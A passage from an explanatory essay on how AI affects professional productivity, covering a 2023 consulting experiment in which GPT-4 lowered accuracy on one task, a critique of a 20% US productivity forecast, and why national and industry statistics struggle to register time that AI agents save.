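An experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023 shows how much the choice of task can matter. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly:

| | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
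| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Consultants who had the introduction saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. They would therefore break even if correcting each extra error took 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245). Lijo gets almost the same figure, 49 minutes, for consultants without the introduction. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that, which is unlikely once a client has acted on it.

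GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably do far better on the same task. But a firm still can't tell from an average score which of its own tasks an agent will handle badly.

### What national productivity figures can show

If agents made professionals much more productive, the gain should eventually appear in official figures for output per hour. Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and an average productivity gain of 175%:

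0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75 = 19.9%

Merali's estimate is probably too high even if his other assumptions are right. The formula uses the share of labour costs saved, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for each task, and using 64% in the formula gives about 7%. Merali also assumes that tasks keep getting 8% faster every year and that firms adopt AI wherever it can help.

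National figures can't confirm either estimate, because they combine every industry and every cause of growth. Suppose lawyers, bankers, consultants and accountants produced 4% of the country's output and AI let them do 25% more per hour. National output per hour would rise by about 1%, and an ordinary change in the business cycle could easily hide that.

Productivity figures for a single industry can miss the time an agent saves. Statisticians often estimate a law firm's output from its revenue, adjusted for price changes. If the firm bills by the hour and an agent halves the time a memo takes, the firm's revenue and hours fall together. Measured productivity would then hardly change, even though the client gets the same memo for half the price.
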